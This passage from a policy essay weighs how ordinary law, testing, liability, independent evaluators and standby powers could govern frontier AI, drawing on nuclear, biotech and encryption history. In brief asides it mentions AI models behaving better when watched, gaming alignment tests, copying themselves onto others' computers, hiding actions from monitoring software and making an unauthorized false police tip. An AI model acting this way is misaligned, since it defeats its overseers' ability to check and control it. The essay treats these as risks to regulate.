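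The AEC also withheld findings about larger accidents. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated the 1957 accident study and raised the worst case from 3,400 deaths to about 45,000. It did not release this work until 1973, when it faced demands under the Freedom of Information Act. The AEC had stopped treating nuclear power as a secret government project but was still hiding evidence of its dangers, which is close to what Hansen means by silencing.

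Outsiders gradually forced the evidence to become public. In hearings that began in 1972, critics questioned AEC specialists about the systems meant to cool a reactor in an emergency, and several specialists admitted serious doubts. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and weapons to another agency. Congress acted partly out of concern about safety and partly because the 1973 oil crisis had made it want a stronger agency for developing energy.

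Dividing the AEC didn't immediately change its culture, because many of the same people continued to regulate the same companies. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. But the regulator could now act on that criticism without having to defend a program of its own. It stopped issuing operating licenses for almost a year and ordered changes at existing plants.

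Nuclear weapons designs never returned to ordinary politics, and the basic secrecy rule of 1946 still applies to them, with good reason. But the Atomic Energy Commission was wrong to treat evidence about reactor accidents and its own conduct as needing the same protection.

### What made the return responsible or careless

Access to evidence mattered most in returning these issues to ordinary politics. Many university laboratories could study the K-12 strain of E. coli, and anyone could try to break a published code. The privacy group's code-breaking machine did more to settle the argument about 56-bit keys than years of official assurances. The AEC controlled most reactor research, so its mistakes lasted longer.

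Relaxing the rules in stages helped because people could stop if something went wrong. The NIH ranked experiments by risk and lowered the requirements as it learned more. The nuclear industry moved much faster than its experience justified. In 1966 American utilities were ordering reactors of about 1,000 megawatts, although no commercial plant in the country had yet produced 300. Stages are only useful if their timing depends on evidence, and with encryption it often depended on lobbying.

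The case for a regulator with no stake in the industry rests mainly on the AEC. The NIH also had a stake, and its guidelines worked well, but the danger turned out to be small, and the agency faced pressure from Cambridge, Congress and scientists who disagreed with it. Encryption had no neutral regulator. The Commerce Department, which took over regulating most encryption exports in 1996, wanted to help companies sell abroad, while the NSA and the FBI wanted to read messages. Their rivalry provided some of the scrutiny that an independent regulator would have given. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry is most dangerous when nobody else can check its work.

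It also matters whether officials can tighten the rules again. The NIH could move an experiment back to a stricter category or withdraw a grant, and the nuclear regulator could shut down a plant. Nobody could recall encryption software once people around the world had copied it. Decisions that can't be reversed, including publishing an AI model's weights, need stronger evidence beforehand.

### Where AI differs

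AI changes much faster than these technologies did. The NIH took more than four years to get from the pause to the first substantial relaxation, but K-12 was essentially the same organism throughout, so a test that reassured people in 1977 was still useful in 1979. AI companies release more capable models several times a year, and by the time outsiders have finished studying one, its successor may have abilities they never tested. An AI model might also behave better when it is being watched, which a bacterium can't do. Regulators would therefore need to repeat their tests on each new model, and could not assume that safety rules would loosen over time, as they did for recombinant DNA.

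The evidence about AI also belongs mostly to private companies. The AEC hid a great deal, but it was a public agency, so Congress could split it up and citizens could demand its records. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't give anyone the right to see a company's internal tests. METR's investigators had six days of access to OpenAI because the company allowed it. Congress and the courts can compel a company to produce records, but usually only after something has gone wrong. To relax or tighten its AI rules as the evidence changes, a government first needs a legal right to collect that evidence itself.

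## How could AI risk be governed without emergency powers?

A legal right to inspect AI companies would not be unusual, since inspectors already visit banks, slaughterhouses and aircraft factories under ordinary law. But people arguing about AI often leave out this kind of law. Opponents of special powers for AI companies then sound as if they think AI is harmless, while anyone who wants strict rules seems to be asking for emergency powers.

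Suppose tests suggest that a company's next model could copy itself onto other people's computers and keep running there. Under ordinary law, a regulator would block the release, publish its reasons and defend them in court if the company appealed. It could do all this while believing that the danger was existential. Officials who deny the danger would let the company release the model, while officials who want exceptional powers might let the leading companies decide in private who may train which models.

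### How strict ordinary law can be

Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed within five months and killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the model in March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months. The FAA called this an emergency order, but it acted under legislation Congress passed decades earlier. It gave its reasons in public, and a court could have reviewed them.

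The 737 MAX also shows how a strict system can fail. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and House investigators later found that some of them knew about safety problems and did not tell the agency.

An AI regulator would also struggle because nobody has a settled way to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control, whereas engineers know how to test a wing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks companies and outside investigators need to produce much more evidence before anyone can write good standards. Ordinary law could require companies to produce that evidence.

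### Amodei's November plan

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
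4. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to improve later ones.
5. The government would slow development by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as releases. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

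This is a proposal for strict regulation, with no special privileges for AI companies. It is much stronger than Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent. But an essay commits a company to less than a draft bill does, so Anthropic's revised draft will be a better guide to what it wants from Congress.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also voluntarily put off training its latest model for at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already let in outside evaluators, and it promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

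The table shows who would control the main tools of ordinary regulation.

| Tool | Who holds the power | Who can take it away | How companies could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and incident reports | A public agency | The legislature or a court | Supplying the agency's experts and definitions, or lobbying to keep its budget small |
| Liability | Injured people, judges and juries | The legislature, by granting immunity | Writing the standards that earn immunity |
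| Evaluators whom a company invites | The company | The company | Choosing friendly evaluators or limiting what they publish |
| Evaluators whom the law requires | A public agency, if it appoints them | The legislature or a court | Offering them better-paid jobs |
| Limits on AI improving AI | Each company now; an agency under Amodei's plan | Each company now; the legislature or a court under the plan | Defining a new model so that few models count |

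### Testing and incident reports

A testing law has to specify which companies it covers. Under a framework that Anthropic proposed in June (Quartz, 2026), the rules would apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The imaginary startup that earns $100 million and trains a very large model would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its model, unless it spent more than $1 billion on research.

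Testing does little good if nobody can act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Companies could weaken such a law without amending it, by persuading Congress to give CAISI too few staff to finish on time.

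The opposite danger is that an agency blocks a model and never reconsiders. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-limited and reversible. It also suggests releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, a kind of access that could have helped Hugging Face in July.

Reporting rules depend on what counts as an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which attacks must be reported, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A law covering only incidents that cause serious damage would have missed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, while one covering any unauthorized action outside the company would have required a report. If AI companies supply most of the expertise behind the definition,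 they may prefer the narrower version. A Center for a New American Security report on AI preparedness (CNAS, 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies.

### Liability

Liability is harder to capture than an agency because a company can't choose which of the people it harms will sue or which judge will hear the case. Legislators can still remove liability, as Congress did for the telephone companies in 2008.

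Rep. Liccardo proposes, in an article from his office, giving AI companies limited immunity from liability under state law. CAISI would identify the industry's best practices for a category of risk, and a company whose models met them would be immune for that category. CAISI would raise the standard as companies improved. This would reward careful companies, but the standard could be too low because it is based on what the industry already does. If all the leading companies monitored their models badly, the best of them would still be protected.

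Amodei's position is safer for the public, since juries could hold a company responsible even if it had followed an outdated rule. But liability comes too late for the worst dangers. A lawsuit might make OpenAI pay for a break-in, but a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

METR's evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

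Karpf had predicted in September that such arrangements would fail. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He argued that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers matched the employee's salary instead, the evaluator would depend on the company's success. Karpf thought the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

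Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stop judging Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

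METR partly answers the concern about money by saying that it takes no funding from frontier companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The one job move Curi mentions was from Anthropic to METR, the opposite of the direction Karpf feared. But Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judge these models.

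METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published on November 5, give both sides some evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled completely would probably not have published the second conclusion.

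However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers could not check most of its reasoning. Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that publishing evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the company, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly evaluators, but the redactions removed much of that protection.

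Amodei's plan would answer part of Karpf's criticism by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power to block models. It would answer more of it if a public agency chose the evaluators and paid them from a charge on the whole industry. The evaluators could then show the agency everything that Anthropic had good reason to keep from its competitors. The agency could also bar them for, say, two years from joining a company they had evaluated, though it would have to pay them enough to accept that condition.

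### Two weeks or three months

Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. His proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment that the company can end at any time.

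The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that promise almost beneath criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, and he considers even six optimistic. If all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, but Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait that long unless its competitors do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do, and that Anthropic could simply stop.

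Amodei responds to calls for a halt by arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. This doesn't explain why the wait should be 14 days, since Anthropic could wait 30 days without stopping.

Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. But he thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. Using its model, his group estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only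 two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These forecasts are uncertain, but they show why a wait would delay progress by less than its full length. Researchers would still have their previous model and could work on other things until the new one became available. For the longer wait, Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the law covers every small improvement. If it covered only "significantly" better models, a company could make ten small improvements instead of one large one and never have to wait.

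Häggström is right that a 14-day wait is very short. The experiment could still be useful if METR checked whether Anthropic kept its promise and published what it found, because legislators would then know whether anyone can enforce a longer wait. Lifland would prefer to limit the compute companies use for AI research. Such a limit might be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether one model is significantly better than another.

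### How competitors could cooperate without a broad waiver

A company that thinks its model is dangerous can slow down without anyone's permission. A White House official told Curi that the companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Companies can also publish their safety methods for others to copy. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert suggested using a standard-setting organization, which antitrust law already allows.

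An agreement to pause is harder to make lawfully. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and tell the other companies, which would pause similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk would be small if each company decided for itself whether to stop, but if they signed a contract to stop together, a court might rule it illegal without considering their reasons.

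In another version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

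Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on safety agreements. Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. One of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to answer promptly, and another preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to withdraw. But customers could still sue, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

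The government could also supervise an agreement between AI companies. Nathan Barnard (2024) explains in *The Defence production act and AI policy* that the Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements between companies that antitrust law would normally forbid. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement under the act would be better than a private pact because the act is established law with public oversight. But the act exists to serve national defense, so officials who used it would have a reason to describe AI safety as part of the contest with China.

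Hanley and Rao, writing in the *Washington Monthly*, offer their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They distrust the companies' motives more than Felstead does. Like them, he opposes a general exemption from antitrust law, but he believes fear of that law does discourage useful safety work. Safety talks can begin before Congress acts, but even well-structured talks can't bind a company that walks out.

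Felstead's preferred solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another. He considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

### A six-month limit on one type of training

For example, suppose Congress has passed a law that lets an AI safety agency limit one type of training for up to six months. Inspectors then find that long periods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, have taught several companies' AI agents to hide their actions from monitoring software. The agency limits every developer to a tenth of the compute that the largest companies now use for this training.

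- **Reasons:** The agency publishes its test results, leaving out details that would help an agent avoid monitoring. Any company can challenge the cap in court, but must obey it in the meantime.
- **Verification:** Outside inspectors compare the training that each company declares with its data centers' records of chip and electricity use.
- **Smaller firms:** Most train far below the cap and can carry on as before. Those near it can use the agency's testing computers and see its safety findings on the same terms as the largest companies.
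- **Expiry:** The cap ends after six months unless Congress votes to renew it on new evidence.

The inspections cost $200 million, and the companies they cover have a combined revenue of $100 billion. If the agency charges each company 0.2% of its revenue, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays $20 million and one with $100 million pays $200,000.

The agency should also say in advance what it hopes to learn. For example, AI agents might now hide their actions in 50 of every 1,000 test runs, and the agency might want a training method that reduces this to one. If researchers find such a method in three months, the agency can lift the cap early for companies that use it. If nobody has found one after six months, the agency has better evidence for extending the cap, but it has to explain why more time would help.

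No company could decide how long the cap lasted, but the cap would still have drawbacks. Useful agents would improve more slowly, and a company might evade the cap by giving the training another name. As with a voluntary pause, developers in other countries could continue training.

### What if legislators are too slow?

An agency can't use powers that Congress has not given it, and AI may become dangerous before Congress acts. Amodei complained in June that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", according to Axios. By September he feared a disaster within six to twelve months. A law that took four years to settle its definitions would come too late to prevent that.

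Congress can sometimes move faster. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing a 269-page discussion draft that contained its main ideas. But passing a bill is harder than introducing one, and the act had not become law by early December.

When legislation is slow, the government can still intervene in AI through the improvised, secretive action that ordinary law is supposed to prevent. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticizes officials for relying on powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give affected companies no due process.

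Standby powers would be a partial solution. Congress would pass a law now that lets an agency act later if it makes a specified finding and follows a set procedure. The six-month cap is one example. IFP, an American policy institute, thinks the evidence already justifies some preparation for slowing automated AI research, but warns that any decision to slow AI should not be made lightly. One practical reason to start early, according to *Radical Optionality*, is that building a capable agency takes a long time. A government that waits until it is certain may have the legal power to inspect a data center but no inspectors who understand what they find there.

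With a law and trained staff already in place, the agency might act within days, as the FAA did in 2019. But a standby power could not help against a danger that lawmakers had not foreseen, or make foreign developers comply. Such a power would also be too slow if a model escaped and did irreversible damage within hours. For that case, the law would have to require companies to have automatic shutdown mechanisms in place before training began.

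A standby power might also outlast its purpose. A 1976 law lets American presidents declare national emergencies and renew them every year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. That is a good reason to make a limit on AI expire unless Congress votes to keep it. The vote would be a weaker safeguard if AI companies had persuaded most of Congress that only they could be trusted with the technology.
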